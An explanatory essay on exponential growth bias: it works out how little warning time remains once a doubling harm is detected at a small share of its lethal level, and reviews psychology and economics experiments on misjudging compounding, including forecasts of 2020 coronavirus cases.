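# Exponential growth bias and the few doublings between detectable and catastrophic harm

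## How a doubling harm goes from one percent to lethal

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a compounding quantity will become. A quantity compounds when it grows by the same percentage over each equal period, as money does at a steady interest rate and bacteria do while their food lasts. Psychologists have measured the bias since the 1970s, mostly with problems that involve no danger. Some harms also compound, and they stay too small to notice for most of their history. Once people notice such a harm, much depends on whether they correctly judge how much time is left.

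In a machine economy, AI and robots would do all the work, including building more robots and factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that physical output could then double about once a year, much faster than any growth people have lived with. Side effects would grow with it. One is waste heat, since nearly all the energy that people and machines use eventually turns into heat. If people first notice such a side effect when it has reached one percent of the level that would kill them, how long do they have left?

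The lethal level is the size at which a harm would kill most or all people, and it counts as 100 percent. The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. The detection threshold is the share of the lethal level at which someone first notices the harm and recognises it as a harm. The warning time is the time between reaching the detection threshold and reaching the lethal level if growth continues. The response time is the time institutions take from detection to a measure that stops the growth, and it uses up part or all of the warning time. Committed harm is the damage still to come from what people have already released or built, even if growth stops today.

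*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet, popularised a French children's riddle about exponential growth. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover its pond in 30 days, choking everything else in the water. The owner puts off cutting it until it covers half the pond, and the child has to say which day that is. The answer is day 29, which leaves one day to act.

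Most retellings stop there, but the lily covers a quarter of the pond on day 28, an eighth on day 27, and only one part in 128, or 0.8 percent, on day 23. An owner who looks that day, a week before the lily covers the pond, sees a small plant and mostly open water. In *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, a lecture on steady growth, the physicist Albert Bartlett used the example of bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At five minutes to twelve the bottle is 3 percent full, and Bartlett asked his audience how many of them would realise then that there was a problem.

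### Warning time and the threshold it requires

Let T be the doubling time and f the detection threshold, written as a fraction. A time t after detection the harm has grown to f × 2^(t/T). It reaches the lethal level when that expression equals 1, so the warning time W satisfies 2^(W/T) = 1/f. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

W = T × log₂(1/f)

A harm at one percent of the lethal level becomes lethal after log₂(100), or about 6.64, doublings. If it doubles yearly, people who notice it at one percent have about six years and eight months left.

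News reports usually give growth as a percentage. *The Limits to Growth* converts a yearly growth rate into a doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the rate, so an economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. The time left after a harm reaches a given detection threshold can therefore vary widely with its growth rate.

| Detection threshold | Doubling times left | Years left, harm doubling yearly | Years left, harm growing 3 percent a year |
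|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.3 | 3.3 | 78 |
| 1 percent | 6.6 | 6.6 | 156 |
| 0.1 percent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 234 |
| 0.01 percent | 13.3 | 13.3 | 312 |

Better instruments add only a few doubling times of warning. An instrument that can detect a harm at a tenth of the size previously needed gives 3.3 more doubling times, which is most of a century at 3 percent growth and a little over three years in a machine economy. If the true lethal level turns out to be twice the estimate, people gain only one doubling time. In Bartlett's story, bacteria that double every minute will fill their bottle at noon, and just before then they discover three empty bottles. The discovery quadruples their space but gives them only two more minutes, because they fill it in two doublings.

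Running the formula backwards answers a more practical question. If institutions need a response time L, the warning time must be at least that long, and so they must detect the harm at or below

f = 2^(−L/T)

A government that needs ten years to get from a first finding to a measure that works could in principle wait until a harm growing at 3 percent a year reached 74 percent of the lethal level. If the harm doubled every year, the government would have to detect it at about a thousandth of the lethal level. For the same doubling harm, a government that needed five years could wait until 3 percent, while one that needed twenty would have to detect it at about one millionth, when few people would call it a harm.

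### What a straight-line forecaster expects

*The Limits to Growth* holds that most people are used to thinking of growth as linear, with a constant amount added in each period. A forecaster who thinks this way sees a harm rise from 0.5 to 1 percent in one doubling time and expects it to keep gaining half a point per period. At that rate the remaining 99 points would take 198 periods, but the harm will cover them in 6.64. If the harm doubles yearly, it will take less than seven years rather than the nearly two centuries the forecaster expects.

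A straight-line forecast still greatly overestimates the time to reach 100 percent when it uses the current rate of increase. At one percent, the harm is rising by about 0.69 points per doubling time, faster than its average over the last doubling, but a line with that slope still takes 143 doubling times to reach 100 percent.

The forecaster can of course look again after each doubling and redraw the line:

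| Harm now, percent of lethal level | Doubling times left by straight line | Doubling times left in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 98 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 23 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

One period after forecasting that 198 periods remain, the forecaster predicts only 98. Someone who noticed how fast the forecasts were falling might guess that the method was wrong, but someone who trusted each new one would act far too late. If an institution needs five doubling times to respond and waits until the straight-line forecast shows five left, it starts when the harm is already at 29 percent and only 1.8 doubling times remain.

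Straight-line forecasts of this kind have been used officially. Around 1970, the normal way to express how long a mineral would last was to divide known reserves by current yearly use, which gave 420 years for chromium. But use was growing by 2.6 percent a year, and *The Limits to Growth* calculated that the reserves would last 95 years if that growth continued. Reserves five times as large would have lasted only 154 years.

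Replacing the straight line with an unbroken exponential fixes a large error but may introduce another in the opposite direction. By the exponential calculation, gold would run out in nine years, or 29 with five times the known reserves, yet miners are still digging it today. The book did warn that prices, substitutes and new mining technology would all interfere with such forecasts, and in its fuller model chromium lasted 125 years.

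### How much of the history is left at one percent

Measured in time, a harm reaches one percent of the lethal level well before the end of its growth, earlier than the lily pond example suggests. A harm that starts at a millionth of the lethal level needs 19.9 doublings to become lethal. It reaches one percent after 13.3 of them, with a third of the time still to come. A harm that starts at a billionth needs 29.9 doublings and has 22 percent of the time left when it reaches one percent.

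The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2007) gives a benign example, the project to read the human genome. By his account, scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1989 and only one percent halfway through the fifteen-year project. Critics said this proved them right, but seven more doublings finished the job. His arithmetic is consistent, since one percent is exactly halfway, in doublings, between a ten-thousandth and the whole. But his figures are suspiciously round, and he was arguing that technical progress is predictable, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

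When a harm grows slowly, a third of its history is a comfortable margin. At 3 percent a year, that third lasts a century and a half. In a machine economy, the warning is short because the doubling time is short. A harm that began at a millionth and doubled every year would run its entire course in twenty years, and people would see nothing for the first thirteen.

### Steady growth and S-curves

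The formula for warning time assumes that growth keeps to one rate all the way up to the lethal level. Most real growth flattens out. An epidemic runs short of people to infect, and a market runs short of customers. The usual picture is an S-curve, or sigmoid: slow at first, then steep, then level. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, a quantity y with ceiling C grows at the rate

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/C)

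where k is the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with C the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is practically an exponential. As y nears C the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

If the ceiling on a harm's growth lies below the lethal level, the harm never becomes lethal. If it lies above, the slowdown near the ceiling adds little warning time. With a ceiling at twice the lethal level, the equation gives 7.6 initial doubling times for the climb from one percent to lethal, compared with 6.6 without a ceiling. With a ceiling only a tenth above the lethal level, the climb takes 10.1.

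The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data determine the growth rate well but fit many different braking terms, because the braking has hardly begun. It constructs a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling, so even infinitely many error-free measurements below that point could not distinguish one ceiling from another. Three perfect measurements would determine a true logistic curve, but real measurements contain errors, and *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) calls it hopeless to infer the ceiling from the left tail alone.

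Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, had the same problem with the epidemic in Spain. They fitted a model with confinement to case data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already visibly bending. The fit gave a 26 percent chance that the measures in force would bring the epidemic to a peak and a 74 percent chance that they would only slow it. (Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April.) The uncertainty persisted even with error-free simulated data, so a bend in the curve is weak evidence that growth is about to stop.

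Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to predict that growth will end sooner than it does. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits typically place the turning point close to the present, and they cite decades of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, adds the example of solar power, where forecasters predicted year after year that installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The essay collects well-known failures, so it can't show how often forecasters predict the turning point correctly.

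The essay's rule for someone who knows nothing about the process is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a harm that began at a millionth of the lethal level and now stands at one percent, the essay's version of this rule gives a two in three chance that growth continues all the way to the lethal level. Anyone who understands what drives the harm should be able to make a better estimate, but the rule alone gives little reason to count on growth slowing before it reaches that level.

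Growth can also speed up. *The Limits to Growth* reports that world population would have taken nearly 250 years to double at its 1650 growth rate and 33 years at its 1970 rate. Growth has slowed since then, to 1.7 percent a year in 1986 and 1.3 percent in 1999, according to Bartlett. A forecast that assumed a constant doubling time would have put later doublings far too late if made in 1650 and too early if made in 1970.

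### Flows, stocks and harms out of proportion

The formula also assumes that harm is proportional to whatever is growing. Many harms rise faster. If damage rises with the square of output, it quadruples each time output doubles, and the warning time from one percent shrinks from 6.6 doublings of output to 3.3. If damage rises more slowly than output, the warning time is longer. Calculating what percentage of the lethal level a harm has reached requires knowing that level, and for carbon dioxide and waste heat *The Limits to Growth* acknowledged in 1972 that nobody knew how much the planet could tolerate.

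It also matters whether the harm comes from a yearly flow or an accumulated stock. Waste heat is close to a pure flow because the Earth radiates it away, so the harm depends on how much machines give off each year. A long-lived pollutant is a stock because it builds up faster than it is removed. While growth continues, a stock fed by a doubling flow soon doubles at the same pace as the flow. This happens because each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth together, as Bartlett points out with the grains on a chessboard (eight on the fourth square, seven on the three before it).

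When output stops growing, harm from a flow levels off, but a stock with no drain keeps rising in a straight line because each year's release adds to what is already there. If output stops growing when the stock is at 10 percent of the lethal level and releases then hold steady, the stock still reaches the lethal level, but in 13 doubling times instead of the 3.3 it would take if growth continued. At 50 percent, holding releases steady delays the lethal level by less than half a doubling time. The stock stops rising only if people cut releases to the amount the drain removes.

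### Measures that take time to work

Finally, the formula for the required threshold assumes that a measure works as soon as it begins, which is wrong when there is committed harm. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to trace the insecticide DDT through air, sea and plankton into fish, assuming that the world began to phase it out in 1970 and stopped using it in 2000. In the model, DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall, and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

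When growth is fast, even a short delay allows much more harm. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, found that cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened, and that the effect of a measure typically showed only after nine days. That is three doublings, or an eightfold rise. Some of the rise came from people already infected when the measure began, and some from continued spread, because the first measures were mild.

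If committed harm will multiply the damage by m after growth stops, institutions must detect the harm at 2^(−L/T)/m of the lethal level, rather than at 2^(−L/T). For a harm that doubles yearly and a response time of five years, the required detection threshold falls from 3 percent of the lethal level to 0.4 percent when m is 8.

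## Experiments with number series, duckweed and compound interest

Anyone who knows a harm's present size and doubling time can calculate the warning time with a logarithm, but most people judge by eye. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years and asked them to estimate its value some years later. A typical series in this line of research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 five years later. About 90 percent of the subjects gave estimates below half the correct value.

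The rise from 148 to 22,000 takes 7.2 doublings, slightly more than the 6.64 needed to go from one percent of the lethal level to the full level. The task is therefore similar to that of someone who has just detected a harm at one percent of the lethal level and wonders how large it will become.

### The right rule with the wrong exponent

Wagenaar and Sagaria wrote the factor by which a series grows in each period as e^b, where e is about 2.718 and the exponent b measures how fast the series grows (in the series above, b is 1). Their model assumes that people know they should keep multiplying but use a different factor:

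α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account, so someone with perfect judgement has a β of 1. The multiplier α is the same for slow and fast series, and Wagenaar later described it as a willingness to produce large numbers.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the 1975 estimates. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw tables of numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs, while α was usually 1.0 or a little more. Starting from 148, someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and predicts 403 for the fifth year, less than 2 percent of the correct value. A straight line through the last two readings would give a higher figure, 613.

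People seem to use the right rule even though their forecasts are less accurate than a straight-line extrapolation. The main evidence is that, in a version of the task where they predicted one year at a time, they multiplied by about the same factor at every step. Their forecasts curved upward, but far too gently. Experience with growth raised α but hardly changed β, so experienced people gave larger numbers without becoming much more sensitive to how fast a particular series was growing.

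The model can illustrate how such a bias would affect warning time. A forecaster with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 perceives a doubling time five times as long as the real one. If a harm stands at one percent of the lethal level and doubles every year, it will become lethal in 6.64 years, but the forecaster would expect it to take 33. When the harm becomes lethal, the forecaster would have expected it to be at only 2.5 percent of that level.

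This result comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to estimate how large an index would become, and no lives depended on their answers. The result is also sensitive to α. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 per year cuts the expected time from 33 years to 20.

### Falling series

Many growing quantities can also be expressed as shrinking ones. Population growth means less land per person, and inflation means that a dollar buys less petrol. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people would judge the shrinking version better, because most of the change has already happened in the numbers they are shown. A yearly series that runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 should reach 3 after another five years, which few readers find hard to believe.

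Thirty-five students in Utrecht were given 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Some of the students predicted the value five years after the last reading. The best quarter of them were about right, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The weakest quarter hardly benefited, and their β was still around 0.2 to 0.3 at best.

Other students had to say when a series would fall to a given level. The right answer was always 1980, five years after the last reading, and the answers were 1980 or 1982 even at the boundary of the least accurate quarter. This result is more relevant to warning time, because someone facing a growing harm needs to judge when it will reach a given level.

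In a second experiment, 27 students viewed 72 sheets of graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and judged which curve would reach the edge first. Both would reach it at the same point. In 67 percent of the judgements, the students chose the curve whose steep part was already visible. The effect was large for sharply bent curves and absent for gently bent ones.

For a harm, the equivalent of land per person would be a safety factor, meaning the lethal level divided by the present level. At one percent of the lethal level, the factor is 100. Each doubling of the harm halves it, to 50, 25 and 12.5, until it reaches 1 at the lethal level. The remaining margin in percentage points would be a poor substitute, because it falls from 99 to 98 to 96 and looks comfortable until the last few doublings.

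The experiments give some reason to prefer a safety factor, but not a strong one. A falling series leaves little room for large errors, because every answer has to lie between the last reading and zero. Timmers and Wagenaar accept this and also argue that rising series were so hard that nearly everyone failed in the same way, which would explain why β had earlier looked like a constant.

### Duckweed and the number of readings

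*The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1979) reports three experiments, based on the lily-pond riddle, that presented growth without numbers. People again underestimated the growth, and their predictions were worse when they saw more observations of the same growth.

The same researchers tested this with numbers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). They showed 128 psychology students at Leiden three, five or seven readings covering the same rise. One group might see 3, 20, 148, while another saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The students had 20 seconds to estimate the value after the same length of time again, if growth continued uninhibited.

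The psychologist Gregory Jones had predicted in 1977 that more readings would raise the forecasts. In his account, people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through the numbers, a curve built from powers of time such as t² and t³, instead of multiplying. Three readings determine a quadratic and five a fourth-power curve, and curves with higher powers rise faster. Timmers and Wagenaar expected more readings to lower the forecasts, because they thought people estimate growth from the first few differences between readings, which shrink when the readings are closer together.

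The forecasts fell as the number of readings rose. For the series from 3 to 148, the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers give these typical forecasts:

| Readings shown | Typical forecast | Simplest polynomial | Steady exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 737 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,625 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,035 | about 8,100 |

Jones's account fits the students who saw three readings very well but doesn't fit the others. But the result doesn't support the rival model much either. In all three conditions β was close to zero (slightly negative with three readings), and only α changed. Students who saw a few widely spaced numbers seem to have expected a large number but took little notice of how fast the particular series grew.

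If people judge a growing harm by the differences between successive reports, a diligent agency that reports every month may alarm the public less than one that reports every few years, because monthly reports show many small increases instead of a few large jumps.

The experiment can't establish that, however, because its extra readings only filled in the same period, whereas real monitoring usually lengthens the record. Real forecasters also see their earlier forecasts fail and can correct them, but the students got no feedback. The effect was about threefold but rested on groups of 16 to 21 people, and among the groups whose readings covered five years it only just reached statistical significance. Frequent readings are still worth collecting, since they improve a fitted curve even when they mislead people judging by eye, but the doubling time is worth publishing with them.

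The argument over the mental process continued. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, reanalysed Gideon Keren's study of cultural differences and argued that a polynomial model explained its results better than a misjudged exponent. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that several studies had documented gross underestimation and that the open question was how people arrive at it.

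The dispute matters less to someone who has to act on a forecast than it did to the participants. Suppose a harm has gone from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1 percent of the lethal level in successive years. A forecaster who fits a quadratic expects it to take another 26 years to reach the lethal level, which is not much better than the 33 from a β of 0.2. Any polynomial eventually falls behind an exponential, and both accounts lead to forecasts that are much too low over seven doublings.

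### Problems with the early experiments

The 1975 study has become the standard citation for exponential growth bias, but the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann thinks it should not be. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the study "seriously flawed" and observes that researchers cite it more and more. Hamann also presents it as a reminder that experienced and well-meaning researchers readily underestimate exponential dynamics themselves, which would mean that the study's own researchers made a version of the error they were testing for.

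One weakness of this kind of task is that 22,000 is the correct answer only if the index keeps multiplying by the same factor, which five rounded numbers do not prove. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and gives 4,353 five years later. Someone who continued the series that way would have matched every reading and still been among those who answered below half the correct value.

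The index also grew implausibly fast, doubling about every eight months, which would multiply it by about 150 in five years. Few people have seen pollution grow like this, so a subject could reasonably expect something to slow it down. The later experiments asked people to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but they may not have been able to set aside everything they know about the world.

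The wording of the 1978 task was also unclear about the target date. In one version, students saw five readings from "the last 5 years" and had to predict the value after another five. Five yearly steps from 148 give about 22,000, but Wagenaar and Timmers used four, which gives the 8,100 in the table. When growth is this fast, the expected answer can easily be wrong, because miscounting by one step changes it by a factor of 2.7.

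The experimenters wanted intuitive answers. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to apply formal mathematical rules and gave them half a minute. An official who has weeks and a spreadsheet can calculate the growth instead of relying on intuition.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact size of the bias than on its existence. The typical answer of 440 from five readings is far below the exponential value, whichever way one counts the years, and far below the polynomial's 2,625. The error also does not seem to come from a general inability to continue a trend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

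β varied too much across these experiments to be a constant of human judgement. It was 0.2 for tables, 0.04 for graphs, more than 0.5 for falling series and about zero for the Leiden students. A forecast of how late a government would react should not rest on any one of these values.

### Savings and debts

Questions about compound interest state the growth rate, so the correct answer is not in dispute and participants don't have to infer from five numbers that the growth is exponential. In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants still expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement.

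Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman brought the bias into economics in 2009. They used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983, which asked people to estimate the interest rate implied by a loan's monthly repayments over a year. About 98 percent guessed too low. Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, held less of their portfolios in stocks, saved less and had lower net worth. The evidence is suggestive, but it rests on a single question, and respondents earned nothing for accurate answers. Their answers also depended on several steps of arithmetic and on what they believed was a normal interest rate.

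A more direct measurement came from Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. These two economists object to the model of Wagenaar and Sagaria because it implies that people misjudge growth even over a single period, before any compounding has taken place. About three-quarters of their own subjects got a one-period question exactly right. In their alternative, people behave as if part of the interest compounded and the rest did not. After T periods at interest rate i, they expect one dollar to become

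(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

The parameter a measures accuracy. (Levy and Tasoff call it α, but it is unrelated to the earlier multiplier.) The formula gives true compound growth when a is 1 and reduces to a straight line, 1 + i × T, when a is 0, meaning the person is fully biased.

One study tested for exponential growth bias in a sample drawn to represent the United States population. Of the 990 people invited, 569 took part online. They had a week to finish and could use any tools or ask anyone they liked. One question asked what fixed sum would equal $100 growing at 10 percent per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but a fully biased person, who ignores compounding, says $300.

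Of the 561 people for whom Levy and Tasoff could estimate a, 184, or a third, had a value within a thousandth of zero. It is hard to get that close by guessing, so these people probably calculated simple interest correctly. Only 4 percent were fully accurate. The article gives the median as 0.53 in one place and 0.6 in another. A person at 0.53 would answer the question above with about $375.

The measure was reasonably stable. Of 126 people who scored as fully biased on the first ten questions and then received no help, 78 scored as fully biased again on the next set. Scores were unrelated to education, age, race or sex. Among the 296 people whose finances were on record, an accurate person had 55 to 90 percent more assets than a fully biased one with similar income and education, though Levy and Tasoff caution that this correlation does not establish a cause.

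The results conflict with the Dutch experiments on one point. The students Timmers and Wagenaar tested expected falling series to fall more slowly than they did. When Levy and Tasoff asked about assets that lose a fixed percentage each period, twice as many people underestimated the final value as overestimated it, as they would if they subtracted the same amount every time. People may approach a list of numbers differently from a percentage, in which case no single model will cover both.

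The next table applies the models to the same harm, which doubles yearly. Like the earlier illustration, its figures are calculated, not measured. The middle column shows how long each forecaster expects the harm to take to grow from one percent to the lethal level. The last column assumes that an institution needs five years to respond, updates its forecast continually and acts when it forecasts that five years are left.

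| Forecaster | Years expected at 1 percent | Years really left when the forecast shows five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exponential | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Levy and Tasoff, a = 0.53 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, β = 0.2, α = 1.1 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Quadratic through the last three yearly readings | 26 | 2.9 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, β = 0.2, α = 1 | 33 | 1.0 |
| Levy and Tasoff, fully biased (a = 0) | 99 | 2.6 |

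All the biased forecasters act too late, but their error at one percent is a poor guide to how late. The fully biased forecaster begins with a forecast of 99 years but gets the coming year's doubling right, so the forecast improves quickly with each redrawn line. The forecaster with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 begins closer to the truth but is left with only one year in the end. Misjudging the growth rate ultimately does more damage than neglecting compounding.

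The median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample does best among the biased forecasters, with 3.4 of the five years needed to respond. This error is much smaller than the 1975 experiment would suggest, but it would still be fatal if the harm is lethal and the response really takes five years.

In Levy and Tasoff's model, people underestimate growth more when the same growth is divided into shorter periods, because there is more compounding to neglect. A fully biased person who hears that a harm grows by 100 percent a year expects it to take 99 years to reach 100 times its starting level, but one who hears the equivalent monthly rate, 5.9 percent, expects it to take about 139 years.

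### Payment, tools and overconfidence

People might do better in these experiments if something depended on their answers. Levy and Tasoff paid participants a fixed five dollars, plus 80 cents for each answer within 10 percent of the truth and smaller amounts for answers further off, and still found the bias. But a few dollars are little compared with a mortgage, and the experiment had no unpaid group to show how much the payments helped.

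Tools were freely available, but few people reported using them. The 6 percent who said they had used an online calculator had a median a of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for those who did not. A calculator evidently can remove most of the error, but people who look for one probably understand compounding better to begin with, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Levy and Tasoff also gave some participants help directly. After the first set of questions, 185 randomly chosen participants saw a graph beneath each new question, showing how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates over a time span they could set. The graph made the simplest questions almost trivial to answer correctly, but it had no statistically detectable effect when the 185 were compared with the 384 who did not see it.

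Levy and Tasoff suggest that the people who could benefit from a graph were already using tools of their own. More intensive help may work better. They cite a field experiment by Changcheng Song in rural China, in which advisers explained compounding in person and savings rose considerably.

A graph or calculator is of little use to people who think they don't need one. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separates arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator solves, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding that growth compounds. Participants in the experiment were paid for good answers, and they strongly overestimated how accurate they had been. The amount they were willing to pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much it would have helped them. Cordes and colleagues conclude that people do not understand where their own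 errors come from.

Levy and Tasoff reported similar overconfidence in 2017, both in people who worked unaided and in people who had a spreadsheet. Overconfidence makes the bias harder to correct than ordinary ignorance, because a person who has confidently applied simple interest sees no reason to hire an adviser, as someone who knew the sum was beyond them might. An official who projects a growing harm along a straight line and concludes that there is plenty of time would likewise see no reason to seek advice.

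American law required lenders to state the annual percentage rate of a loan, so that borrowers no longer had to work it out. This remedy did not depend on people noticing their mistake. In a later study, Stango and Zinman found that the gap between the interest rates paid by the most and the least biased borrowers narrowed where the authorities enforced the rule.

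## How people forecast coronavirus cases in 2020

In March 2020, confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States doubled about every three days, rising from a few dozen to 200,000 within the month. Researchers could now test exponential growth bias on a harm that was compounding while people answered. Hardly anyone in the earlier experiments on pollution indices and savings had reason to fear the growth they were judging.

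*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They overestimated the number for the first three days and underestimated it for the last two, so they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7 percent.

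If participants had simply thought the outbreak was small, they would have guessed too low for every day. Conservatives misjudged the growth more than liberals did, and they also guessed too high at first.

However, the task tested people's knowledge of case counts as well as their judgement of growth. Someone who had only a vague idea of the case count and gave similar figures for all five days would also have guessed too high at the start and too low at the end. Experiments that give participants the starting number and the growth rate avoid this problem.

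### Growth rates and doubling times

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described an imaginary country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and asked 227 students at Swiss universities how many cases it would have in 30 days. They asked the students to answer by intuition, without a calculator. The students took part on 25 and 26 March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. Most of them were studying subjects such as law, medicine and architecture.

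Some students were told that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and the rest were told that cases doubled every three days. Both describe the same growth and lead to about a million cases. The median estimate was 15,000 among students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time.

Cases double ten times in the 30 days. Students who saw the growth rate answered 15,000, which is only 3.9 doublings from 974, as if cases doubled every 7.6 days. Students who saw the doubling time answered 256,000, which is 8.0 doublings, or one every 3.7 days. Measured in doublings, stating the doubling time removed about two-thirds of the error, although 256,000 is still only a quarter of the right answer.

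If cases had risen each day by 26 percent of the original 974, they would have reached about 8,600 after 30 days. Even the typical student who saw the growth rate gave a higher answer than that, and so allowed for some compounding. The students did better when growth was slower. At 9 percent a day, or doubling every eight days, the country would have about 13,000 cases after 30 days. The median answer was 5,000 from students given the growth rate and 15,000 from students given the doubling time.

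A doubling time probably helps because it simplifies the arithmetic. If cases double every three days, a reader can forecast a month ahead by doubling ten times. With the equivalent daily growth rate of 26%, the reader would have to multiply by 1.26 thirty times, which few people can do in their heads.

Most of the students knew about the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had answered the question about fast growth, 83 percent of those who saw the growth rate and 91 percent of those who saw the doubling time thought most answers were too low. Most of their own answers were also too low. A general warning that people underestimate exponential growth is evidently not enough to correct a forecast.

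### What slower growth would save

A government deciding whether to act against an epidemic has to compare fast growth with slower growth. Schonger and Sele asked the same students how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing slowed the spread. They described the slowdown either as a cut in daily growth from 26 to 9 percent or as an increase in doubling time from three days to eight. The measures would prevent about 985,000 infections, nearly all of the million expected without them. The median answer was 8,600 when the question used growth rates, less than 1 percent of the correct figure, and 82,000 when it used doubling times, about 8 percent.

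Some of this error follows from the first, since a person who expects 15,000 cases cannot expect to avoid a million. But students who got this question first also gave answers far below what their own forecasts implied. Schonger and Sele compared each student's answer with the difference between that student's forecasts for fast and slow growth. The answers came to about 37 percent of that difference when growth was described as a rate and 14 percent when it was described as a doubling time.

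Students who had already made the two forecasts were more consistent, at 69 and 81 percent. Anyone judging a measure that slows growth would do well to write down both forecasts before estimating its benefit. Otherwise, an official may recognize all of a measure's drawbacks but only a hundredth of its benefit.

### Asking for a date

The 227 students were about half the participants in an experiment that Schonger and Sele (2020) report in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. The other 232 students read about the same disease but had to say how long cases would take to reach a million.

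| Question | Right answer | Median, growth rate given | Median, doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The medians of students who saw growth rates are all whole months, so many of these students may have been guessing in months, and the right answer for fast growth happened to be one month. The medians of students who saw doubling times are more convincing, because ten doublings of eight days each take 80 days, and so many people are unlikely to have arrived at 80 by guessing.

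Errors also look smaller in days than in cases. A student who predicts a million cases ten days too late is wrong by a factor of ten about the number of cases on the predicted day. But the share of people who underestimate growth does not depend on the unit, and it also fell when students forecast the date instead of the number of cases. For fast growth, it fell from 90 to 42 percent among students who saw the growth rate and from 67 to 21 percent among those who saw the doubling time.

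Estimating warning time means predicting a date, so this result is encouraging. It agrees with Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment, in which students were nearly right about when a falling series would reach a given level. It also casts some doubt on warning times calculated from forecasts of size, such as the 33 years expected by a forecaster with a β of 0.2. People might do much better if they were told the lethal level and asked when the harm would reach it. But an official often sees only a series of case counts, and nobody has agreed on the level that matters.

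### Linear and logarithmic charts

In 2020 most people saw the epidemic as a line on a chart. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis but equal multiples on a logarithmic one, where the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth therefore appears on a logarithmic axis as a straight line, which people are good at extending.

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. When growth averaged 31 percent a day, forecasts from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while those from linear charts were too low. Forecasts from logarithmic charts were still better when growth averaged 34 percent.

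When growth was faster, people underestimated it on both linear and logarithmic charts, and they did worst on linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000 instead of 1,000. The taller axis flattened the early part of the curve, as happens when a newspaper plots a country with few cases beside one with many, but it made no difference on logarithmic charts. The simulated growth slowed a little each day to resemble the real epidemic, which made the task easier for people who expect too little growth.

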